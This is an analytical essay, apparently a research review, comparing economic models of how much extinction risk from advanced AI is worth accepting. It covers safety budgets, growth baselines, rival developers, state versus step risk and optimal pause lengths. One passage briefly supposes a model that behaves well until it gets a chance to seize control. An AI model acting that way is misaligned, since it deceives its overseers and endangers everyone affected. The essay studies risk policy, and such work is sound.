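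Companies' own spending is harder to count. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, using what Gan calls best-effort labels. Its compute and infrastructure bill was $5.56 billion in the second quarter, and at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that were research, safety compute would cost around $1 billion a year at this one company, before salaries. The real figure could easily be half that, since the 73% includes compute for free users.

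The philanthropic total is 0.006% of US GDP, which is about $31 trillion. Even if companies spend several times as much, the combined total is far below the third of 1% in Jones's slides. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Growiec and Prettner go further and call the underinvestment "colossal". They find that even if the risk were as low as Yann LeCun thinks, their planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it. But no available safety measure is guaranteed to do that. Their figure corresponds to the willingness to pay in Jones's model before adjusting for how well the spending works, so it can't show by itself that current budgets are too small.

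A better argument is that safety spending would need to lower the risk only slightly to justify its cost. As Jones notes, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify spending heavily to prevent catastrophe without giving any weight to future generations. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $3.4 trillion. Spending 1% of US GDP for ten years would cost less, about $3.1 trillion. This year's $1.9 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by about one in 1.8 million.

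This is a strong case for spending more than the world does now, because current budgets are tiny and a very small reduction in risk would justify an increase, but it is much weaker support for spending 1% of GDP. With a 1% risk and Jones's values of φ and ξ, ten years of spending at that level would lower the risk by only 0.03 percentage points, well short of the 0.1 points needed. With square-root returns the reduction would be 0.10 points, roughly enough to break even. At low levels of spending, the required reduction is also uncomfortably small, since nobody could ever check whether a grant had reduced the risk of extinction by one in 1.8 million.

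### Money, people and access

Jones's planner can spend trillions of dollars from the first day and get the full effect, but people who fund AI safety say they can't spend what they already have fast enough. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its scaling up, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organisations, describes "top talent" as the bottleneck. A recruiting post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, but that most of the money is waiting for a tiny number of advisers to vet projects.

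All of these statements come from people trying to hire, who have a reason to stress the shortage. Coefficient's own record suggests that spending can grow despite the shortage. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, and it approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to bring mathematicians into the field. It also encourages grantees to offer higher salaries, the usual way to attract talent with money. Nobody has measured whether people hired this way are as productive as those already in the field, either.

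More money removes some limits only slowly. Coefficient says organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. Philanthropic funding would take more than four years to reach 1% of US GDP if it kept growing as fast as it did in 2026, and more than seven years if it doubled every year.

Jones's model leaves out the time the safety field may need to learn how to use money. When he shortens the time until the danger arrives from ten years to five, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 16.9% of GDP, because the planner has fewer years in which to buy the same protection. If the field does need years to learn, a shorter deadline also makes each dollar less effective, and the best budget could fall.

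Access to the most advanced models is even scarcer for researchers outside the companies. A grant can pay for computing time but can't make a company open an unreleased model to inspection. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offers a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI labs under independent supervision. Inside the companies, compute is the scarce input, and safety teams compete for it with paying customers and the researchers building the next model.

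## What the world without AI is assumed to look like

Every risk cutoff comes from comparing two futures, so it depends as much on the world without AI as on the world with it. In Jones's central case, welfare is 341.7 with AI and 325 without. If welfare without AI were 1% higher, the cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 3.9%. A modeller who gets everything about AI right can therefore still give bad advice if they are careless about the world without it.

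Jones assumes a comfortable world without AI, in which consumption grows by 2% a year forever, 1% of people die each year, nothing threatens humanity as a whole, and nobody else builds AI once the planner has rejected it. All four assumptions are debatable, and some matter far more than others.

### Growth without AI

Jones takes his 2% growth rate without AI from US history. Growiec and Prettner also use historical data but choose 1.75%, which would raise Jones's cutoff to 5.4%. The slower the world grows without AI, the more AI adds, and the more risk the planner will accept.

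Both figures may be too high. In a survey of growth research, Jones himself argues that US growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years because people stayed in school longer, talent and capital moved to better uses, and the world put more of its effort into research. None of these trends can continue forever, so growth could slow markedly. Falling birth rates could slow it further. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, points out that women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average. In standard growth models, new ideas come from people, so living standards eventually stop rising if the population shrinks. But many talented people in China and India, and many women, never had the chance to become inventors, and giving them that chance would raise growth even without AI.

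Economists who make long-range projections generally agree that growth in global GDP per person will keep slowing in the coming decades, according to *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025). *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation* (Guillemette, 2025) projects that this growth will fall from about 2% a year today to 1.25% by 2050 and change little after that.

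The table shows Jones's cutoff with different baselines and everything else unchanged:

| Growth without AI | Where the figure comes from | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Stagnation starting today | 12.2% |
| 1% | Illustration | 7.3% |
| 1.25% | OECD projection for the world after 2050 | 6.6% |
| 1.75% | Growiec and Prettner | 5.4% |
| 2% | Jones | 4.9% |
| 3% | Illustration | 3.4% |

A slowdown has to come soon to change the cutoff much. The cutoff would be 5.9% if growth slid gradually from 2% to 1.25% by 2050, and also if growth stayed at 2% for 50 years and then stopped completely. The OECD figure may also be too pessimistic for the running example, which uses US consumption. Part of the global slowdown comes from emerging economies running out of technology to copy as they catch up with the richest ones, and US growth never came from catching up.

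With logarithmic utility, raising baseline growth from 0% to 3% lowers the cutoff only from 45% to 32%, because 10% growth is a large gain over any of these baselines. Houlden tested the baseline in Jones's simpler model, where society chooses how long to run the AI and growth stops when it is off. He allowed 2% growth with the AI off and spread the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility and a hazard of 1% a year, the optimal running time fell from 37 years to 15. In another case the planner no longer started the AI, though most other results changed only modestly.

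### Ordinary deaths and Bostrom's calculation

Jones assumes that mortality without AI stays at 1% a year forever, although medicine improved for well over a century without AI. This assumption makes little difference if AI only speeds up growth, but a big difference if AI also halves the death rate. In that case the cutoff is 29%, but it falls to 18% if ordinary medicine would have achieved half of the reduction anyway.

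Bostrom has the opposite worry, that people think the world without superintelligence is safer than it is. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless something slows ageing. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

His 97% cutoff assumes that people either launch superintelligence now or never do. The 40 years of remaining life without it are roughly worldwide life expectancy at birth (about 73 years) minus the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 years with it are how long people would live on average if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year.

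The 40 years without superintelligence hardly affect this result, because 1,400 years with it is so much longer. If ordinary medicine doubled the 40 years to 80, the cutoff would still be 94%. Bostrom also tries a gain of only 20 years, in case ageing proves harder to stop, and the cutoff drops to 33%. The baseline matters more when the gain is that small. If ordinary medicine would have supplied 10 of the 20 years, the cutoff would be 17%.

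Bostrom leaves discounting out of this calculation and adds it only when he considers the best time to launch. Applying his middle discount rate of 3% a year to the choice between launching and never launching lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are then too distant to count for much. He also allows for a person's thousandth extra year being worth less than the tenth. With a curvature of 0.26, which he takes from health economics, this lowers the undiscounted cutoff only to 93%.

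In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation covers only people alive today, when he and many others also care about future generations. Bostrom says openly that he takes this perspective and leaves the interests of future people for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown reckless advice while still publishing the case for it. Anyone who wants humanity to continue after their own death has a reason to set a cutoff below 97%.

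Häggström also doubts that many people would trade even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, and people do accept dangerous operations, although they choose those for themselves. Häggström argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk on everyone's behalf. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and this objection applies even if every number in the calculation is right.

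Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die, which creates another difficulty. A plan to kill 97% of people at random and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42. The calculation therefore favours this plan, though nearly everyone would call it monstrous. An online critic put this to Bostrom and added that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, since 3% of humanity could at least have descendants. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk under its assumptions. He said it was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it ignores how the gains and losses are distributed. He also thinks that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead.

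The reply is fair, but it limits what the 97% can be used for. Unlike Jones's cutoff, which reflects everything his planner values, Bostrom's reflects only average remaining life, so someone could accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still refuse a 5% risk.

### Other dangers to humanity

Bostrom also argues that the world without superintelligence is exposed to other existential dangers, such as war and engineered pandemics. Jones leaves these out, and so do Growiec and Prettner in their main results. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who argue that stagnation can be dangerous, are an exception.)

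The risk of extinction from natural causes is the easiest to estimate. Humans have been around for roughly 300,000 years, and if asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers had even a 0.01% chance of wiping them out each year, they would almost certainly not have survived that long. Mammal species typically last hundreds of thousands of years or more, which also suggests a low risk and avoids the objection that nobody would be here to notice if humanity had died out. Growiec and Prettner, drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord, put humanity's expected lifespan with only natural dangers at a few hundred thousand years or even millions, which implies a hazard of about 0.0003% a year or less.

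There is no such record for man-made dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, and even with a hazard of 1% a year, humanity would have had a 44% chance of surviving this long. The available figures are therefore guesses. Growiec and Prettner think that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten humanity's expected lifespan by a factor of 10 to 100. Subtracting AI's share from the Metaculus forecast leaves a risk of about 2% by 2100. Growiec and Prettner also report Ord's total for the same period, about 17%, of which AI contributes about 10 points. Ord counts any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower.

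| Dangers other than AI | Hazard per year | Jones's cutoff if AI removed them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers only | 0.0003% | 4.9% |
| With nuclear and biological weapons | 0.003–0.03% | 5.0–6.3% |
| Metaculus total without AI | 0.03% | 6.3% |
| Ord's total without AI | 0.09% | 9.1% |

Hazards this small can matter because they recur every year. At a discount rate of 2%, the planner looks about 50 years ahead, so a hazard of 0.1% a year matters roughly as much as a one-time risk of 5%. If AI removed a hazard of 0.1% a year, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%, and if it removed a hazard of 0.2%, the cutoff would rise to 13.8%.

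Growiec and Prettner's results change even more. With 10% growth, a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 3%, their planner refuses any risk above 0.001%. If AI removed a background hazard of 0.1% a year, that planner would accept a risk of about 3.2%, more than 3,000 times as much, and would build AI if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% were correct. Their utility function gives extra consumption almost no value, so the planner values even a slightly safer future far more than a much richer one. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that a reduction in background risk would favour building AI, but they think the danger from misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude larger. That may be true, and it would be a good reason not to build AI, but the 0.001% cutoff would still depend on the assumption that a world without AI is perfectly safe.

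All these increases assume that AI would remove the background hazard, and nobody has shown that it would. If AI left a hazard of 0.1% a year unchanged, the cutoff would be 5.0%, barely different from Jones's figure. The hazard would then act like a slightly higher discount rate with or without AI, as Houlden notes and as Growiec and Prettner also note. The cutoff would be 7.3% if AI halved the hazard and 0.3% if AI doubled it.

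AI could reduce background risk or add to it. Growiec and Prettner suggest that AI could design vaccines, enforce nuclear disarmament or help people settle other planets, but also that it could design deadly pathogens or make nuclear escalation more likely. Bostrom expects a well-aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, but warns that systems just short of that level could spread the ability to make such weapons and might even provoke a major war. The protective effects mostly require a very capable, well-aligned AI, while a much weaker system could help someone make a weapon. Assuming that AI removes all background risk from the first day is probably too generous, although a delay matters less than one might expect. If AI removed a hazard of 0.1% only after 20 years, the cutoff would still be 8.1%.

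### When someone else would build it

Jones's planner decides for the whole world, but if a single company or government turns the technology down, a rival may build it anyway, and humanity then faces the rival's risk.

This changes the cutoff in a simple way. Suppose that if one developer holds back, a rival builds the same AI at the same time with probability q, and that the rival's version carries a risk of δᵣ. The highest risk at which the developer should go ahead is then

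δ* = q × δᵣ + (1 − q) × 4.9%

If the rival is certain to build, q is 1 and the decision depends only on which developer is safer. Jones's 4.9%, growth, curvature and the value of life no longer matter. If the rival has an even chance of building and its risk is 10%, the cutoff is 7.4%. If its risk were only 2%, the cutoff would be 3.4%, so a developer more dangerous than its rivals should be stricter with itself than Jones's planner would be.

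Nobody has measured the difference in risk between developers, and each has an interest in believing that its own AI is safer. Suppose two companies each think that their own AI carries a 6% risk and the other's 10%. If each is sure that the other will build, both build, though both would prefer that nobody did, since 6% is above the 4.9% cutoff. Growiec and Prettner similarly describe the AI race as an equilibrium in which no credible coordination is possible. They add that an agreement within the United States would fail if China and other countries didn't cooperate.

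The argument also holds only if one developer's decision to build stops the other from building. If both build and their risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe in this example is 15.4%, higher than if either built alone. A successful first system might protect the world from a dangerous second one, but that is a further assumption.

How likely a rival is to step in depends partly on policy. According to Bostrom, the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a company that stopped alone would soon lose its place. He warns that a national ban could push the work underground or into less cooperative countries. A tightly enforced global ban would prevent this, but he fears that it could become permanent by default and that its enforcement system could turn authoritarian. Monetary costs alone wouldn't change Jones's answer much. If enforcing the ban cost 10% of consumption every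 year forever, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 5.7%. A loss of political freedom could matter far more, but the model doesn't include it.

A permanent ban on dangerous AI also wouldn't have to include existing AI. Growiec and Prettner note that narrow AI could raise productivity without machines taking over. If it added half a percentage point to growth, as the economists' forecasts imply, advanced AI would have less left to add, and the cutoff would fall to 4.1%. But the dangers of today's AI would remain, and Bostrom points out that a pause would prolong the world's exposure to them.

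Society could also build advanced AI later. A planner who could have the same AI in ten years at a 2% risk should accept no more than 3.3% today, since refusing now no longer means going without for ever. Each alternative gives a different cutoff for building now:

| What happens if the decision-maker holds back | Cutoff for building now |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds it, and the world is otherwise safe | 4.9% |
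| Nobody ever builds it, but society keeps today's AI and grows by 2.5% a year | 4.1% |
| The same, with a hazard of 0.1% a year that advanced AI would remove | 8.8% |
| Society builds it in ten years at a 2% risk | 3.3% |
| A rival builds it at once at a 10% risk | 10% |

At a risk of 5%, the AI researchers' median estimate, the planner builds in two of these five cases and refuses in the other three. Which case applies depends on who is deciding. Governments negotiating a worldwide treaty can choose between never, later and now, so the bottom row is no reason for them to go ahead. The bottom row may be realistic for a single company, but only if the company has good evidence that its rivals would build anyway and that their AI would be more dangerous than its own.

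## Whether danger comes from time or from progress

A society that delays advanced AI by ten years still faces ten years of risk from nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and today's AI. Whether the delay also changes the risk from advanced AI depends on how that risk arises. If a dangerous system puts people at risk every day it runs, the total risk depends on how long it runs before something safer replaces it. If the danger comes from switching the system on for the first time, the speed of progress may not matter.

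*State risk* is danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. *Step risk*, which some papers call transition risk, comes with each advance in technology, however long the advance takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an online reference entry, traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid impact, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year for it to happen in. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of a step risk is building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate, so that the danger is over if the AI turns out to be safe.

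If all research stopped tomorrow, state risk would continue and step risk would end. A stockpile of nuclear weapons is a state risk because war or an accident could happen in any year. Testing the first bomb was a step risk, and physicists on the Manhattan Project had to work out beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A deployed AI model that someone could misuse any day is also a state risk. It lasts until the developer withdraws the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded copies.

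A single training run is harder to classify. It is a pure step risk only if any problem appears immediately. If the model behaved well until it got a chance to seize control, it would endanger people for as long as they kept using it, and the step risk would become a state risk.

The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. It also argues that most existential risk comes from steps, because most such risk is man-made. That argument is weak, since nuclear stockpiles are also man-made, yet they stay dangerous for as long as they exist.

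### How speed changes the total

Trammell and Aschenbrenner get their main result by adding up the same danger in a different order. Write A for the level of technology and h(A) for the hazard rate at that level. The cumulative hazard H is a sum over time, but it is also a sum over technology levels:

H = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) × (time spent per unit of A) dA

With state risk alone, moving faster shortens the time spent at each level and changes nothing else, so it cannot raise H. People living through an acceleration may see the hazard rise, because more dangerous technology arrives sooner, but they also get past it sooner. Stagnation is the worst choice, because a hazard that never falls eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but humanity would have to live through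 the nuclear standoffs again.

Even when all the danger is state risk, a temporary burst of progress doesn't always reduce it. If the hazard doesn't fall towards zero fast enough, H is infinite and the burst makes no difference. If slower growth later offsets the burst, H can rise, because society spends less time at an earlier level and more time at a later, possibly more dangerous one.

To include step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. The danger accumulated at each level is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). State risk is the case where ζ is 0. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves the time spent at each level, so the accumulated danger stays the same. When ζ is above 1, the hazard is convex in speed, so running two risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other.

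Take three technology levels that normally last ten years each and contribute 2, 6 and 1 percentage points of cumulative hazard, after which the danger ends. Now suppose that society halves its speed through the second level, so that it lasts twenty years:

| Rule | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, any rule | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 8.6% |
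| Slowdown, state risk (ζ = 0) | 2 | 12 | 1 | 15 | 13.9% |
| Slowdown, step risk independent of speed (ζ = 1) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 8.6% |
| Slowdown, hazard rising with the square of speed (ζ = 2) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5.8% |

Stopping for good is different from slowing down. If all the danger is step risk, a society that stops after level 1 never faces the other 7 points. If it is all state risk, staying at level 1 adds 0.2 points of risk every year, reaching 9 points after 45 years. Anyone who cares only about the next few decades may therefore want to stop even if all the danger is state risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

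Real dangers are probably a mix of state risk and step risk. Suppose that 1 of level 2's 6 points is state risk and the other 5 are step risk that is convex in speed, with ζ at 2. At s times the normal speed, the total for that level is 1/s + 5s. This total is lowest, at about 4.5 points, at 45% of normal speed, and it rises to 10.5 points at 10% of normal speed. Slowing down therefore reduces risk only up to a point, and stopping is never the safest choice in the long run while any state risk remains.

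This can reverse the decision in the running example. Suppose the AI researchers' 5% describes a ten-year transition, and ignore the effect of speed on when the benefits arrive. If the 5% is all state risk, finishing in five years lowers it to 2.5%, well below Jones's cutoff of 4.9%, while taking twenty years raises it to 9.8%. If the hazard instead rises with the square of speed, the risk is 9.8% for the five-year transition and 2.5% for the twenty-year one. Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk, so it stays at 5% however long the transition takes.

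The differences are larger at the AI Futures Project's 75%, which Gan splits evenly between state and step risk. If the takeoff took twice as long at every stage, and nobody used the extra time to make AI safer, the probability would rise to 87.5% with an even split. It would rise to 94% if all the danger were state risk, stay at 75% if it were all step risk independent of speed, and fall to 50% if the hazard rose with the square of speed.

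The effect of a delay also depends on when in the takeoff it occurs. Gan compares several rules that each delay AI by up to a year. If safety research turns out to be useless, capping the share of computing power that goes to capability research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their AI research with models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds time late in the takeoff, when the models are most dangerous.

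A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even though nobody learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This result relies on Gan's assumption that step risk is independent of speed. If the hazard is convex, rushing to catch up could add more risk than the pause removed, which is one form of the concern called *overhang*. Without convexity, a steady slowdown can lower the risk only through what people learn in the extra months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, sets out this trade-off.

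### Richer societies and safety

So far the hazard at each technology level has been fixed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second mechanism, society can lower it by giving up consumption. In their model, the technology level A sets the most that people could consume, and a planner chooses the share x that they do consume. The rest goes to safety, including consumption given up by leaving dangerous technology unused. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, so it rises as technology improves and falls when people consume a smaller share.

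While people are poor, the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so the planner eventually starts to cut x and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this inverted U an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution, which can rise and then fall as countries develop.

The hazard falls fast enough to leave a chance of permanent survival only if β exceeds α, meaning that a society could make itself safer by putting all the gains from new technology into safety and consuming no more than before. Growth also has to continue, and with the values used in the simulation, exponential growth is enough. If technology grew only as a power of time, that power would have to be above five.

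The third condition is a curvature above 1. At 1 or below, the planner keeps finding extra consumption too attractive, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Chetty's work among the evidence for values above 1, but his estimates averaged below 1 even after adjustment. If curvature is that low, faster growth can shorten the time humanity expects to survive. High curvature makes a rich society careful in this model, but it also makes Jones's planner refuse AI.

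Their simulation starts in 1949 and sets today's hazard at 0.1% a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rises for about another 25 years, to around 0.16%, and in the long run falls by 0.4% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. Leaping ahead by ten years' worth of technology raises that by 0.7 percentage points. That small gain would disappear if the leap itself added a 1.1% chance of catastrophe.

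The simulated planner also spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, so with these numbers the right safety budget today is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this is potentially unappealing and attribute it to the simple formula they chose for the hazard.

If policy responds to danger, even step risk that is convex in speed can fall when progress speeds up, because the planner reacts to the more dangerous years by tightening safety. Once the planner has started paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

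ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β and γ both at 2, the limit is 3. But this assumes that one safety measure covers every experiment under way, as testing wastewater for new diseases does. Protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy separately doesn't, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula gives too much weight to shared measures.

### When safety can't keep up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give the most useful warning about the result, a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed schedule regardless of technology. The hazard is A × x, where technology A grows as (1 + t)^k and x, which now stands for safety policies and tools, shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². The cumulative hazard is finite if k is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

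If the hazard starts at 5% a year and k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving forever. If an acceleration raises k to 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but too slowly to keep the cumulative hazard finite. The chance of survival is then about 40% after a century and zero in the long run.

Laws and treaties plausibly move on a roughly fixed schedule, since better computers don't make legislatures pass bills faster. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo similarly argue that slower progress gives institutions and safety research time to catch up, and that harms may be harder to fix once a technology is widely used. Safety research could depend on either time or progress, because better AI may speed it up too.

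The counterexample matters because AI progress is not the uniform acceleration that the main result describes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together, vaccines as well as engineered viruses. They say that speeding up or holding back particular technologies may do far more good than changing the overall pace. The theorem doesn't cover a boost to AI alone, so the 2024 draft doesn't support the conclusion that the newsletter *Faster, Please!* drew from it in *AI acceleration*, that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all."

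*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a forum post about an earlier version of the model, offers a partial reply. It suggests that growth may favour safety over capabilities, because very rich donors fund AI safety, while ordinary consumer spending funds AI development, for example through advertising. This was reasonable when the field was small, but it is hard to reconcile with the sums that companies now spend on AI. The post also gives a reason to expect the opposite. AI development may be easier to divide among many people than safety work, so extra money would speed up development more.

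Another objection is that real policy may be far from optimal, partly because countries can free-ride on each other's safety spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or overturn their result. But they argue that policy only has to respond to wealth eventually, so only a severe and lasting failure would outweigh the benefit of growth. This is fairly convincing for dangers that build up over centuries, but much less so for an AI takeoff that lasts 18 months, because governments may not have time to correct their mistakes.

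A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thinking of advanced AI, worries that the argument fails if the peak in risk is high enough. With pure state risk, the reply is that stopping short of the peak still makes catastrophe certain eventually, but that can take a long time. If crossing the peak carried a 50% chance of extinction, a society that stopped at today's risk of 0.1% a year would take almost 700 years to accumulate the same risk. A planner who discounts the future at 2% a year would much prefer to stop. The commenter suggests spending more on safety to flatten the peak instead of hurrying over it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not object to that, and they say explicitly that their argument is not against regulating risky technologies.

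The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the 2020 version on different grounds. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he thinks the worst dangers come from technology, whereas that model tied them to consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the hazard depend on the level of technology, and believe this meets the criticism. This change works for technologies that are dangerous only when used, because a planner can restrict their use, but not for an AI that is dangerous as soon as someone builds it.

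### From "faster is safer" to a safest speed

The paper's claim has become more careful. In the 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the tradeoff between growth and survival typically illusory, and say that concern for survival should usually favour faster progress. In the December 2025 version, they instead look for the growth rate that minimises risk, which is typically positive. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so the tradeoff exists only above it.

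Passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, explain the change. If the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate can be finite, but any state risk keeps it above zero. The 1/s + 5s example works the same way.

This version is easier to defend, but it gives less guidance. A positive safest rate rules out freezing technology for ever, at least for someone who wants humanity to survive indefinitely, but it doesn't establish whether AI is already moving faster than that rate. 2PM then advises executives that risk "is outrun", which is true only below the safest rate. The rate also applies to technology as a whole, so the safest speed for AI alone could be much lower.

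### Measuring the split

Few calibrations try to measure how much of the danger from AI is state risk and how much is step risk. The danger is all step risk in Jones's build-or-forgo model and all state risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which covers every man-made danger. Gan assumes an even split but also reports how one result changes if all the danger is state risk. For a regulator to have any chance of keeping its promises on both risk and delay, safety research must then be at least 66% as productive as in his main scenario, up from 57% with the even split.

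The effects of time, capability and speed are hard to separate because all three have increased together in AI. Researchers would need cases where they vary separately. They could follow a model that stays in use without changes and see whether serious incidents continue at a steady rate, which would suggest state risk, or cluster just after release, which would suggest step risk. To test for convexity, they could compare periods when companies released new models in quick succession with periods when similar advances were further apart. Models that anyone can download would suit the first test well, because the developer can't quietly update every copy. Researchers would have to adjust for the number of users, though, and the timing of fraud or hacking incidents may be weak evidence about the timing of a takeover.

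The *Deep dive* post is pessimistic about estimating such models from history. For the version it discusses, researchers would need past data on the size of the safety sector and on the chance of a man-made existential catastrophe. According to the post, data on the safety sector would be very hard to get, and data on the chance of catastrophe would be close to impossible to get.

It would be easier to ask forecasters better questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress, but the rapid scenario also has more capable AI by 2030, so the answers don't separate the effect of speed from the effect of capability. A survey could instead ask for the chance of catastrophe if AI stayed at today's level for twenty years, if it reached a stated higher level in five years, and if it took twenty years to reach that level. The answers would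 still be opinions, but modellers would no longer have to make up their own split between risk from time and risk from progress.

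## Whether waiting makes AI safer

People who want to slow AI down usually want the extra time for safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes pacing as moderating when a country develops AIs above a given level of capability, mainly to minimise existential risk. A pause can achieve this only if safety improves during it, what researchers learn works on the stronger systems that come later, and development doesn't catch up afterwards in a way that brings the danger back. Even then, waiting has drawbacks, so a planner needs to know how fast safety improves.

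### When to stop waiting

Launching advanced AI today carries some risk of catastrophe, p, and safety research may lower that risk at a continuous rate of k a year. If p is 20%, waiting one year reduces the launch risk to about 18% when k is 10%, and to about 7% when k is 100%. During the wait, some other disaster could strike first, at a background hazard rate of m a year.

If society launches after t years, the chance that everything goes well is e^(−mt) × (1 − p), where p is the risk at that time. Waiting a little longer improves the odds of a good launch at a rate of k × p. It also risks a disaster before a launch that would have worked, which costs m × (1 − p). The planner should therefore wait as long as

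k × p/(1 − p) > m

and launch once p has fallen to m/(m + k). From a starting risk of 20%, the rule gives these waits in years:

| Fall in launch risk per year (k) | m = 2.5% | m = 1% | m = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| 5% | 0 | 3.6 | 46 |
| 10% | 0 | 7.9 | 30 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

Fast progress shortens the wait because researchers soon finish most of the work. Slow progress can make waiting pointless, unless the background hazard is tiny. With m at 1%, the wait is longest when the risk falls by roughly 10% a year. In much of the table, the choice of m matters even more than the choice of k. The choice of m depends on what the planner counts as a disaster.

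Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder as a minimal version of this trade-off. If m covers only the extinction of humanity, 0.1% a year is a plausible value, and with k at 10% the planner launches at a risk of about 1%. A government that fears for its own survival in a nuclear war might put m at 1% and launch at a risk of 9%. The rule gives no weight to the years before the launch. If safety never improves, the planner therefore launches at once whatever the risk, since a steady background hazard would eventually kill everyone.

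### Whose deaths count during the wait

Bostrom does value the years before launch, and his background hazard is ordinary death. An average of 40 remaining years makes m 2.5% a year, and a successful launch cuts it to about 0.07%. Each cell below shows his best wait without discounting, then with a discount rate of 3%:

| Safety progress | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
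|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None / none | None / none | None / 29 years |
| 10% a year | None / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years |
| 50% a year | 7 / 7.5 months | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years |
| 90% a year | 8 / 8 months | 1.3 / 1.3 years | 1.7 / 1.7 years |

(Anyone using the full table should know that one entry is probably a misprint. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year it gives 14.3 years without discounting, while Bostrom's formula gives 31.4.)

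With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, Bostrom's planner waits eight months. A planner who counts only human extinction, and puts its chance at 0.1% a year, waits 30 years. At Bostrom's death rate, more than half of the people alive today would have died by then. The two planners agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety improves, so research on AI would not settle their disagreement.

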